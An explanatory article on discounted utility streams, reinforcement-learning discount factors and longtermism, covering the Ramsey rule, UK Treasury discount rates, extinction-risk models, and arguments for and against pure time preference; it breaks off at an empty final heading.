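# Discounted utility, longtermism and the evaluation of endless futures

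## Utility streams, discount factors and longtermism

Discounted utility is the standard way in economics, and in much of artificial intelligence, to put a single value on outcomes that unfold over time. It gives benefits less weight the later they arrive, then adds up the weighted benefits. Longtermism is the view that the value of our present options depends mainly on their effects on the far future, and its simplest defence gives a benefit the same weight whenever it arrives. Discounting and equal weighting therefore value long futures differently. Endless futures raise a further difficulty, because a sum with equal weights may be infinite or fail to exist, while a discounted sum usually stays finite.

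### Streams and their sums

A utility stream is a sequence of values u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, one for each period or generation, which may have no last term. Each value might stand for the welfare of everyone alive in a given year, or for a score that a machine earns at a given step. The discount factor γ is the number between 0 and 1 by which we multiply the weight of a unit of value for each further period of delay. A unit of value now has weight 1, a unit in the next period has weight γ, and a unit in the period after that has weight γ². The discounted sum of the stream is

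V = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + ...

With γ = 0.95, a unit of value ten periods away has a weight of about 0.60.

If no period's value exceeds a fixed number M, then V is at most M × S, where S is the series 1 + γ + γ² + ... with no last term. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). The discounted sum therefore cannot exceed M/(1−γ), however long the stream runs. At γ = 0.95 and M = 1, an endless stream in which every period has the maximum value is worth 20. If values instead grow by 6% a period, no fixed M bounds them, and the sum is infinite again because 1.06 × 0.95 is greater than 1.

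Without discounting, γ equals 1 and the bound disappears. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) then both sum to plus infinity, so total value gives no reason to prefer the second, although it is better in every period. With γ = 0.95, the two streams are worth 20 and 40. Other streams have no total without discounting. For example, the running total of (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

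### Three reasons to discount

Economists usually discount consumption (the goods and services that people use) rather than welfare, and they quote a yearly discount rate r instead of a factor. The two are related by γ = 1/(1 + r), so a rate of 3.5% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.966. In *Discounting for Public Policy*, the philosopher Greaves (2017) sets out the value function that most of this literature shares. It adds up the welfare of everyone alive at a given time, multiplies the total by a weight for that time, and sums the results across all times. As she points out, the formula does not require the weight to fall over time. The weight could be 1 throughout, so a falling weight needs a reason.

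Pure time preference gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later. On this view, a headache next century matters less than an identical headache today, even if it is certain to happen and the sufferer is no richer than we are.

Another reason to discount future benefits is that they may never arrive. If a catastrophe that would cancel all later benefits has probability q of striking in any year, a benefit t years away arrives with probability (1−q)ᵗ, so its expected value shrinks exactly as it would under a discount factor of 1−q. The arithmetic is the same as for pure time preference, but welfare that does arrive counts in full, and lowering q raises the weight of everything that comes later.

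Wealth also matters, because an extra £100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If later generations are richer than we are, extra consumption will add less to their welfare than it would to ours.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the UK government's guidance for appraising public projects, set a separate rate for each reason for discounting: 0.5% a year for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for the wealth effect, for a total of 3.5%. The catastrophic risk rate covered disruptions much less severe than the end of the world, such as natural disasters, and included a small premium for risks that move with the economy. For effects on health and life, HM Treasury used 1.5%. It left out the wealth effect on the ground that an extra year of life does not yield less welfare as incomes rise.

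The usual way to combine these quantities is the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the welfare from one more unit of it falls by about η per cent, so that welfare falls at a rate of ηg a year. The evaluator also discounts the welfare itself at rate δ, so the two rates add.

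*Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's draft of the same survey, reports that Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives r = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus arrived at 5%, and Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely to this difference in r.

Only δ discounts welfare itself. The term ηg converts consumption into welfare, so someone who thinks that a person's happiness counts the same in any century can accept it. Had Stern set δ at zero, he would still have discounted consumption at 1.3%. If later generations are poorer than we are, g is negative and ηg makes their extra consumption count for more. Even Stern's δ of 0.1% was an allowance for the chance of extinction, which he included there because he had no separate term for it. A discount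 factor γ therefore corresponds to r when it multiplies money, and to δ plus any allowance for risk when it multiplies welfare.

The rule is also a simplification. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, warned against taking it too literally. They kept δ at 0.5% but changed the other inputs, checked the result against bond yields, a survey and foreign guidelines, and recommended a rate of 3%, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and 1% for project risk. The University of York (2026) reported in November that the government had lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in the Budget. According to Freeman and Groom, the new rate does not split into the same three parts as the old one.

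### Agents, rewards and the effective horizon

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, the stream depends on what the system does. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. Different policies lead to different reward streams, so a designer who wants to call one policy better than another needs some way of ranking streams. The standard choice is again the discounted sum. (Hutter multiplies it by 1−γ, so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. This rescales every policy's score alike and leaves their order as it was.)

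The sum runs over infinitely many steps, but most of its weight lies near the start. The effective horizon is the period that carries most of the weight, and there are two common ways to measure it.

With a discount factor γ, the weights of all steps add up to 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.95 the total is 20, so the whole endless future weighs as much as 20 steps at full weight. Steps beyond the first 20 still count, and they carry about 36% of the total weight.

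The other measure is the point h that divides the total weight in half. The weight from step h onwards is γʰ/(1−γ), a fraction γʰ of the total. Setting γʰ = ½ gives h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ), or about 13.5 steps at γ = 0.95. Hutter accordingly says that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further ahead than about 10 to 20 cycles. At γ = 0.99, the two measures are 100 steps and about 69 steps.

Neither depends on how long the agent has been running, so it looks as far ahead in its millionth cycle as it did in its first.

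### Time consistency

An evaluator is time-consistent if the plan it ranks best now still ranks best when the time comes to carry it out, unless it has learned something new. Geometric discounting with a constant γ is time-consistent. Suppose a plan brings a loss C at step 2 and a benefit B at step 3. Its value is −γ²C + γ³B at step 0 and −C + γB at step 2. The second expression is the first divided by γ², which is positive, so both have the same sign, and a plan worth adopting at step 0 is still worth carrying out at step 2. More generally, the relative weight of two future steps depends only on the gap between them, which stays the same as both draw nearer.

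An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and weighs those steps equally can fail badly here. In an example from Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is worth (k−1)/k in cycle k, so it is worth nothing in the first cycle, ½ in the second, ⅔ in the third, and so on towards 1. If the agent considers only the present cycle and the next, waiting always looks better, so it plans to collect in the next cycle. When that cycle arrives, it makes the same comparison and waits again, so it never collects the reward. An agent with γ = 0.95 would plan from the outset to collect a reward of 0.8 in the fifth cycle, and would follow that plan.

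Discount rates that fall with delay cause a milder version of the same problem. Under the February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury applied 3.5% to the first 30 years of a project and 3% to years 31 to 75. Imagine an investment that costs £100 in year 40 and returns £103.20 in year 41. A government using this schedule today would approve the investment, because its 3.2% return exceeds the 3% rate for those years. If the government applied the same schedule afresh in year 40, it would use 3.5% and reject the same investment.

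When weight depends on delay alone, only geometric weights avoid this problem. Attaching the weights to calendar dates also avoids it. Hutter shows that an agent keeps to its plans if the weight for each cycle k is fixed permanently, for instance at 1/k². With those weights, the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

Time consistency in this sense concerns decisions still to come, so it does not rule out regret. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts his future enjoyment by 60% a day but counts past and present enjoyment equally. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday, because the extra day's discount makes the two worth only as much to him as 0.8 of a doughnut on Tuesday. On Tuesday he still prefers the one. By Wednesday both days count the same to him, and he wishes he had chosen the two. He could have foreseen this regret on Monday, but he would not have reversed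 the choice at any point while he still could.

### Longtermism and its three assumptions

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, define longtermism as the view that how good our available actions are depends mainly on their potential effect on the far future. This is a claim about value, and a claim about duty goes further. Thornley's *Summary*, a short account of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, distinguishes their thesis about the value of our actions from their thesis about what we should do. A person could accept the thesis about value and still hold that morality permits us to favour people alive now.

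The most direct argument for the claim about value requires three assumptions, which Tarsney and Wilkinson call additivity, impartiality and risk neutrality. They use "value location" for anything that carries part of a world's value, such as a person, a moment or a place in space and time.

- Additivity: the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the values at its locations.
- Impartiality: every location has the same weight in that sum, wherever and whenever it is.
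- Risk neutrality: the value of a risky option is its expected value, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one programme would save a thousand lives this year and another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If survival would lead to a trillion further lives, each worth as much as one of ours, the second programme has an expected value of a million lives. This calculation uses additivity to sum the value of the trillion lives, impartiality to count them fully even though they come later, and risk neutrality to multiply the total by one in a million. Philosophers have also argued for longtermism from theories that give weight to average welfare, equality or caution under risk, though those arguments are more complicated.

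The discounted value function in Greaves also adds up values across people and times and handles risk by expected value. It departs from the longtermist's assumptions only on impartiality, because it gives unequal weights to locations at different times. But those unequal weights also produce the bound M/(1−γ). With equal weights, a world with value 1 at each of infinitely many locations has the same infinite total as a world with value 2 at each, and saving a life changes neither total. The problem arises even if an endless future is uncertain, because any probability above zero of infinite value makes the expected total infinite. If infinite disvalue is also possible, the expected total may be undefined. Tarsney and Wilkinson call it naive to accept these conclusions, since nearly everyone would judge the second world better than the first, and they look for a way to extend the sum that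 agrees with that judgement.

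## How discounting shrinks the far future

Anyone who gives later welfare a steadily smaller weight has an argument against longtermism. It runs as follows:

1. Welfare t years from now has weight γᵗ, where γ is below 1 and is the same for every year.
2. The welfare that our choices can affect in a single year grows more slowly, in the long run, than these weights shrink.
3. Therefore, after some date, all the later effects of our choices put together have almost no weighted value.
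4. Some of our options would do substantial good before that date.
5. Therefore effects after that date are not what mainly makes one option better than another.
6. Longtermism holds that they are.

Few people would deny that we can do substantial good soon, so a longtermist has to reject either the constant discounting in step 1 or the limit on growth in step 2. Most reject the discounting because they think a person's welfare matters equally whenever she lives. If the date were ten million years away, however, a longtermist could accept everything up to step 5 and lose very little, since nearly all of those years belong to the far future.

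### How quickly the weights fall

If a stream has the same value every year and a constant discount rate applies to welfare itself, the share of the total weight after year T is γᵀ, where γ is the annual discount factor.

| Yearly rate | Share after year 100 | Share after year 1,000 | Share after year 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | 6 × 10⁻⁴² % |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

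At a discount rate of 1% a year, everything after year 1,000 carries about 0.005% of the total weight. At 0.1%, it carries about 37%, and the share doesn't fall to about 0.005% until year 10,000. Cutting the rate to a tenth makes the same decline take about ten times as long. The 0.5% rate that HM Treasury set for pure time preference leaves about 0.7% of the weight after year 1,000.

### Growth that is slower than exponential

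The assumption of a constant stream may be too pessimistic, because later centuries could hold far more people. Suppose settlers leave Earth in every direction at a fixed speed. After t years they have reached everything inside a sphere whose volume is proportional to t³. If every settled region produces the same value each year, the yearly total also grows in proportion to t³.

In percentage terms, this growth slows over time, from about 3% a year in year 100 to 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.03% in year 10,000. A discount rate of 1% lowers the weights by about 1% every year. The weighted value of each year therefore rises until about year 300 and falls after that. At a rate of 0.1%, the turning point comes at about year 3,000. The same thing happens with any growth that is slower than exponential, because its yearly percentage eventually drops below any fixed rate and stays there.

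Expansion makes the later years count for more. With cubic growth and a discount rate of 1%, about 1% of the discounted value lies after year 1,000, compared with 0.005% for a constant stream. Even with cubic growth, only about 0.0003% lies after year 2,000.

Only exponential growth that continues forever at a rate no lower than the discount rate would avoid this result. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) gives a reason to doubt that such growth could continue. If world income per person started at $12,000 and grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Even cubic growth may be too optimistic, because it requires each new place to supply a continuing stream of value, as Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. If each place instead supplies a fixed stock of materials or energy, growth in proportion to t² may be a better model.

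### The numbers behind strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the most important decisions we face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years from now.

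The argument needs an estimate of how many people are still to come. It uses six scenarios from work by Toby Newberry, three of which include digital life, meaning conscious beings that run on computers.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
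| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The scenarios differ by so many powers of ten that the largest ones account for most of the expected number of future lives, even at tiny probabilities. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way without digital life adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate. They repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust such speculative scenarios. The lowest figure, 10¹⁴, is for a civilisation that never leaves Earth and never includes digital life.

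Even if the future is large, the effects of an action might fade before they reach most of it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world, once entered, tend to last for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest example, so an action that makes extinction less likely affects every later century.

They compare such actions with giving out bednets against malaria, which saves about 0.025 lives per $100. With 10²⁴ future lives, they estimate that $100 spent on pandemic preparedness adds 200 million lives, and that $100 spent on making advanced AI safe does as much good as saving a trillion. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the estimates drop to 0.02 lives for pandemic preparedness, slightly fewer than for bednets, and 100 for AI safety. They acknowledge that the AI figure rests on judgement. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1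 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

A positive discount rate greatly reduces these totals. At 1% a year, an endless constant stream counts only as much as 101 years at full weight. Each scenario is then worth roughly its number of lives per century, and only if civilisation is at its full size from today. The 10¹⁴ lives on Earth shrink to about 10¹⁰, and the estimated benefit of the AI spending falls from 100 lives per $100 to about 0.01, which is less than bednets achieve. On these figures, AI spending and bednets do equally well at a discount rate of about 0.4% a year.

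In the larger scenarios, the weighted total depends on how soon people expand into space. If they filled the Solar System by year 1,000, the lives from then on would have a weighted total of about 5 × 10¹⁴, even at a 1% discount rate. A longtermist who expected very fast expansion could therefore accept a 1% rate and still give most weight to effects more than a century away. If people filled the Milky Way in year 100,000, the weighted total would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ lives at a rate of only 0.1%. The largest totals in the table depend on lives so distant that almost any constant rate makes their weight negligible.

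### Discounting for the chance of extinction

Longtermists accept one reason to give later welfare less weight, which is that the people concerned may never exist. Ord rejects pure time preference but agrees that risk can justify discounting. He would rather include the risk directly, as a probability for each possible length of the future, because risk can vary over time and our choices can change it.

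A constant yearly risk of extinction, h, acts like a discount factor of 1−h, or a discount rate of almost exactly h when h is small. To find the expected number of years that humanity has left, add up the chances of reaching each year:

1 + (1−h) + (1−h)² + ... = 1/h

A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% gives an expected duration of 1,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that natural causes of extinction alone would leave humanity at least 87,000 more years in expectation, a yearly risk of at most about 1 in 87,000. Estimates of the risk are much higher when they include human activity. Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) by 2100 at one in six. If every century carried a one-in-six risk of extinction, the expected duration would be six centuries, and the 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth would shrink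 to 6 × 10¹⁰.

### Does high risk make prevention less valuable?

Thorstad argues that lasting danger to humanity weakens the longtermist case, even though reducing danger seems to do more good when the danger is greater.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction R, so the expected value of the future is v(1−R)/R. The future is then worth four centuries if R is 20%, and 999 centuries if R is 0.1%.

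Now suppose that we cut the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, so that f = 0.1 turns 20% into 18%. The chance of getting through the century rises by fR. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1−R)/R for everything afterwards, which comes to v/R. The action is therefore worth

fR × v/R = fv

and the risk has dropped out. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. A higher risk gives us more danger to remove, but it also leaves a shorter future to save, and these effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth just one century of human life, which is a great deal but nowhere near the totals in the table.

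Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If the risk is 20% and we cut it by a tenth in every century, the benefit is still only five-ninths of v. If the value of a century grows in proportion to t³, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60v if the risk is 20% and about 75 million v if it is 0.2%. Growth can therefore make cutting the risk enormously valuable again, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. An opponent of longtermism who believes the risk is high and lasting can thus discount the far future heavily without appealing to pure time preference.

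The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. On this view, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity faces a few dangerous centuries and will be fairly safe if it survives them. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v. If the later risk is only 0.01%, it is worth about 160v. These high values depend on the dangerous period being short. With a later risk of 0.1%, the value falls to 2.8v if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries and to 0.1v if it lasts fifty, because humanity will probably not survive to the safe period whatever we do now.

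Thorstad examines three reasons to expect risk to fall rapidly and finds all of them weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds no detailed account of how this would reduce the risk so much. Another is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in ten thousand for the next century, compared with one in six for all risks. Engineered diseases and hostile AI could follow the settlers.

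Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument more seriously. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who consider the risk high blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

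These objections leave the time of perils hypothesis unproven, but they do not show that it is false. Thorstad also leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one article. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Even a moderate probability matters in an expected-value calculation. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the case worth 160v, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should value the action at about 16v, which is 160 times its value under constant risk. But 16v is still only sixteen centuries' worth of value. To reach anything like 10²⁴ lives, a longtermist also needs a large expansion or a much lower risk in later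 centuries.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

Suppose we do not know the right discount rate and think 1% and 5% are equally likely. The average of the two rates is 3%, but if we average the weights they give, the equivalent constant rate depends on the delay. At 100 years, a rate of 1% gives a weight of about 0.370 and a rate of 5% gives about 0.008. Their average is 0.189, the weight that a constant rate of 1.7% would give. At 1,000 years, the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average weight, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.07%. As the delay grows, the equivalent rate falls towards the lowest rate we consider possible. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument in 1998.

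Weitzman's argument depends on averaging the weights, which economists have disputed. Greaves describes an objection by Christian Gollier, who showed in 2004 that averaging future values gives the opposite result. Over 100 years, £1 grows to £2.70 at 1% and to £131.50 at 5%. The average is £67.10, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3%, and this rate rises towards 5% over longer periods. According to Greaves, most participants in the debate now think something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though they disagree about why.

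The puzzle does not arise for survival risk. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the overall chance of surviving 100 years is the average of the chances in the two cases. Survival is also evidence for the lower risk, so people still alive after 100 years should be about 98% confident that the risk is 1%. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows how this kind of uncertainty makes a longer past predict a longer future, even though the risk itself never changes.

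*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies the same reasoning to the 0.1% a year that Stern allowed for extinction. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate should be at most 0.01%. If we consider 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely, the average rate over 10,000 years is about 0.017%, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

Averaging in this way raises the expected value of the future but answers only part of Thorstad's objection. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth v/10 whatever the constant level of risk, so uncertainty about that level doesn't change the value of the cut. Uncertainty does matter for an action that removes a fixed amount of risk, such as deflecting an asteroid. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% in every century and 0.5v if it is 0.2%. With equal credence in both, it is worth about 0.25v, nearly all of it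 from the low-risk case.

If the possible risks extend down to zero, the expected duration can become infinite. Suppose the yearly risk is constant but unknown, and every value between zero and 1% is equally likely. A risk of h gives an expected duration of 1/h years, which we average over the whole range. Risks between 0.1% and 1% contribute about 230 years to the average. Risks between 0.01% and 0.1% are only a tenth as likely, but they give durations ten times as long, so they contribute another 230 years. Every further factor of ten adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many of them, so the average is infinite. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, points out that this happens even if we are certain that the true risk is above zero, and so would expect a finite duration if we knew its value. Options with infinite expected totals are then as hard to compare as endless streams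 without discounting.

The expected duration grows toward infinity very slowly as we allow lower annual risks. If we rule out risks below one in a billion a year, it falls to only about 1,600 years. Someone who treats each factor of ten between one in a billion and 1% as equally likely gets about 62 million years from the same range. Uncertainty about survival can therefore support a short or an enormous expected future, depending on how much probability we give to very low risks.

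### Comparisons that no discount rate changes

Some long-term options rank the same way whatever the discount rate. Ord represents humanity's future as a curve that shows how much value exists at each moment, with the area under the curve as the total value. An action that makes every future moment 1% better multiplies the total by 1.01. Reducing an immediate risk of extinction also multiplies the expected total. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, the expected value of the future rises by a factor of 81/80, or 1.25%. Reducing the risk is therefore better than the 1% improvement, however long the future is.

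Ord's calculation uses no discounting, but adding it would not change which option ranks higher. Discounting replaces the total value of the future, V, with a smaller total, V′, so the improvement adds 1% of V′ and the risk reduction adds 1.25% of V′. The same holds for any weights that make V′ positive and finite, including weights from discount rates that fall over time. More generally, the discount rate cannot affect the choice between two options if one option's benefits are the same multiple of the other's at every date.

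This condition is quite strict, since it requires an immediate risk and an improvement that begins now and lasts for the whole future. If the 1% improvement began only in year 200, it would add about 0.14% to the value of a constant stream at a discount rate of 1%. Without discounting, it would still add almost 1% to the value of a future that lasted a million years.

Speeding up progress does not meet the condition either. Suppose the future is worth 1 a year for the first 100 years and 10 a year from then until year 1,000,000. Bringing the better period forward by one year, without changing the end date, replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 10. Without discounting, this raises the total by about nine parts in ten million. Reducing the risk of immediate extinction enough to raise the future's expected value by one part in a million would be slightly better. At a discount rate of 1%,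 the same speed-up raises the weighted total by about 0.8%, thousands of times as much as that reduction in risk would.

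## Whether later welfare should count less

Once we have allowed separately for risk and growing wealth, the only reason left to discount is pure time preference, δ. Anyone who chooses a positive δ is making the moral claim that a person's welfare matters less because she lives later.

### The case for equal weight

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that when someone lives makes no difference to the value of his happiness from a universal point of view. He allowed that we know less about our effects on later people, but that is a reason to weight those effects by their probability. Frank Ramsey agreed, and in 1928 he called discounting later generations "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination", as Dubey and Laguzzi (2021) recall in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*.

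People don't have to be utilitarians to reject pure time preference. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, rejected it. The philosopher Simon Caney, another critic, argues that being born later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing.

Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. Few people think that a death counts for 1% less with every extra mile between us and the victim. If miles don't reduce the importance of a death, it is hard to see why years should. Later effects may be less certain, and later people may be richer, but we can allow for uncertainty and wealth directly, and neither changes by the same percentage every year.

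These arguments are strong if the question is how much a person's welfare matters from an impartial standpoint. But we also have reasons to care more about some people than others because of how they are related to us.

### Favouring our own descendants

Most people think parents may, and to some extent must, put their own children before strangers, but they don't conclude that strangers have a lower moral status. Philosophers call a parent's reasons for doing this agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting.

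Kenneth Arrow and other economists suggested that these reasons might justify a positive δ. Even Nicholas Stern, who rejected pure time preference, thought this argument had some force. Mogensen develops it as "discounting for kinship" in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*. The next generation is made up of our children, nephews and nieces, and the one after that is made up of our grandchildren and their cousins. The family tie weakens with each generation, and so does the extra concern it justifies.

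Parfit had objected that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen answers with a familiar case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto one other person. Diverting it may be permissible, but you would have a much stronger reason not to if that person were your own child.

Parfit's other objection is that a constant discount rate eventually counts remote descendants for less than strangers alive today. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, and that basic concern remains when the tie has faded, so a descendant should never count for less than a stranger. At 1.5% a year, welfare 500 years away has a weight of about 1/1,710. Anyone who used that weight without breaking this rule would have to value one of us at least as much as 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He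 suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

A simple formula captures the idea. Let s be the weight of a stranger's welfare relative to our own, and let only the extra weight, 1−s, shrink at 1.5% a year:

weight after t years = s + (1−s)/1.015ᵗ

| Years from now | Constant rate of 1.5% | Same rate with s = 1/500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.226 | 0.227 |
| 500 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
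| 1,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.0020 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁵ | 0.0020 |

The two schemes are almost identical for the first century. After that, the rate implied by the right-hand column drops to about 0.3% a year by year 500 and practically zero by year 1,000. Partiality can therefore support a positive δ for a while, but not a weight that shrinks by the same percentage every year for ever.

The floor matters a great deal for longtermism. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives. If each of those lives had a weight of only 1/500, the figure would be 0.2 lives, still eight times what $100 spent on bednets achieves. An endless stream with the same value in every period would again have an infinite total, because adding 1/500 forever gives no finite sum.

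Kinship also raises the question of whose relatives count. Suppose a Danish voter must choose between cutting emissions, which will mainly help people in poor countries a century from now, and paying for clean water in those countries today. Most of the people in both groups are strangers to her, so kinship gives her no reason to favour those alive today.

Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for humanity as a whole. He imagines two parents, Hiroko and Nadezhda, who can save two of three drowning people only if they act together. The three are Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to both parents. Neither parent has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Everyone now alive might likewise have a shared reason to put the next generation first.

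Mogensen argues that the floor remains even if the agent is humanity as a whole, to which no living person is a stranger. If we discovered human beings on another planet, we would owe them some concern. It is only an accident that there are none, and the floor should not depend on that.

A discount rate that falls with delay also leads to the reversals described earlier, in which a government approves a plan and later wants to abandon it. Mogensen doesn't find this troubling, because successive generations are different people with different loyalties and need not agree. His reply is more convincing over centuries than over decades, since many of the people who make a plan will still be alive ten years later.

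### Nearness in time itself

In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) goes further than Mogensen, arguing that nearness in time always strengthens some of our duties, whether or not we are related to the people concerned. He imagines someone locked in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd has discussed the case with would stop the first.

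Lloyd's explanation starts from the events that a person can still influence. We share most of these with people who live a few days from now, but fewer with people who live in seventy years, because many of the events will be in the past by then. He suggests that this shared responsibility creates a special obligation, as friendship or a common nationality might. The obligation doesn't favour people who are nearer in space when lives are at stake, so he can accept Cowen and Parfit's view that distance in space doesn't matter morally and still deny that the same is true of distance in time.

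The evidence for this view is fairly weak. Lloyd's report of what people say about the bunker is informal, and some of them may assume that seventy years is long enough to evacuate a town, even though the case rules that out. He also admits that he can't yet define how much two people's areas of influence overlap, partly because the future may have no end.

Lloyd also insists that the weight given to later welfare should never fall below some minimum. Under any constant discount rate, a billion deaths eventually matter less than one death today. At 1% a year, this happens after about 2,100 years. He finds this extremely implausible, and he thinks we have a general duty to save people that doesn't depend on when they live.

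### How much the present would have to save

Economists often defend a positive δ by pointing out how much the present generation would have to give up without one. If δ is zero, a small yearly benefit that lasts for ever will eventually outweigh any sacrifice we make today.

Suppose each person has £2,000 of capital that earns 5% a year, people live on this income, and saving is the only source of growth. If they spend the whole £100 every year, their consumption never changes. If they save a share s of it every year, their capital and consumption grow by 5% × s a year.

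The best plan is to save until the return on capital equals the rate at which society discounts consumption, which the Ramsey rule gives as δ + ηg. (Here η again measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer, and g is the growth rate.) With δ = 0 and η = 1.5, we have

5% = 1.5 × g, so g = 3.33% and s = 3.33/5 = ⅔

People would live on £33 in the first year, and consumption would take about 34 years to reach the £100 they could have had from the start. The rate of return cancels out, so with δ = 0 the best saving rate in this model is 1/η. In 1996 Arrow also arrived at a saving rate of at least two-thirds, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

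Discounting welfare reduces the burden, but only a high rate reduces it much. With δ = 1.5%, the best saving rate is still about 47%. Lowering it to 20% would require δ = 3.5%, which would give the welfare of people a century from now about 3% of the weight of ours.

A stronger aversion to inequality (a higher η) also lowers the best saving rate, without discounting welfare. The rate falls to one-third if η is 3 and to 20% if η is 5, because extra consumption for richer descendants counts for much less. But η also applies to people alive today. At η = 3, an extra pound is worth eight times as much to someone with half your income, so rich people could save less for their descendants but would have to give far more to poor people now.

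Mogensen, citing Greaves, notes that assumptions about technical progress also matter. In a standard growth model in which new technology drives all long-run growth, people need to save only enough for capital to keep pace with income. If owners of capital receive one-third of income, the best saving rate with δ = 0 is one-third of 1/η, or about 22% at η = 1.5. Arrow's high figure depends heavily on a model in which growth comes only from saving.

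We could also accept that saving two-thirds of income would have the best results but deny that anyone must do it. Many people think morality lets us give our own interests extra weight, so a person may keep money that would do more good elsewhere. Parfit preferred this way of avoiding excessive sacrifice. He thought that if there is a limit to what one generation owes to later ones, we should state that limit rather than discount later welfare.

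Discounting is a poor substitute for such a limit, because it reduces the importance of later welfare even when protecting it requires no sacrifice from us. Suppose two ways of burying nuclear waste cost the same. One will kill one person next year, and the other will kill 1,000 people in 500 years. At 1.5% a year, the 1,000 later deaths count for only about 0.6 of a death today, so discounting favours the second method. Concern about how much we must sacrifice can't justify that choice, because both methods cost the same.

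A limit on duty does reduce what longtermists can demand of us. It leaves their claim about value untouched.

### Markets and voters

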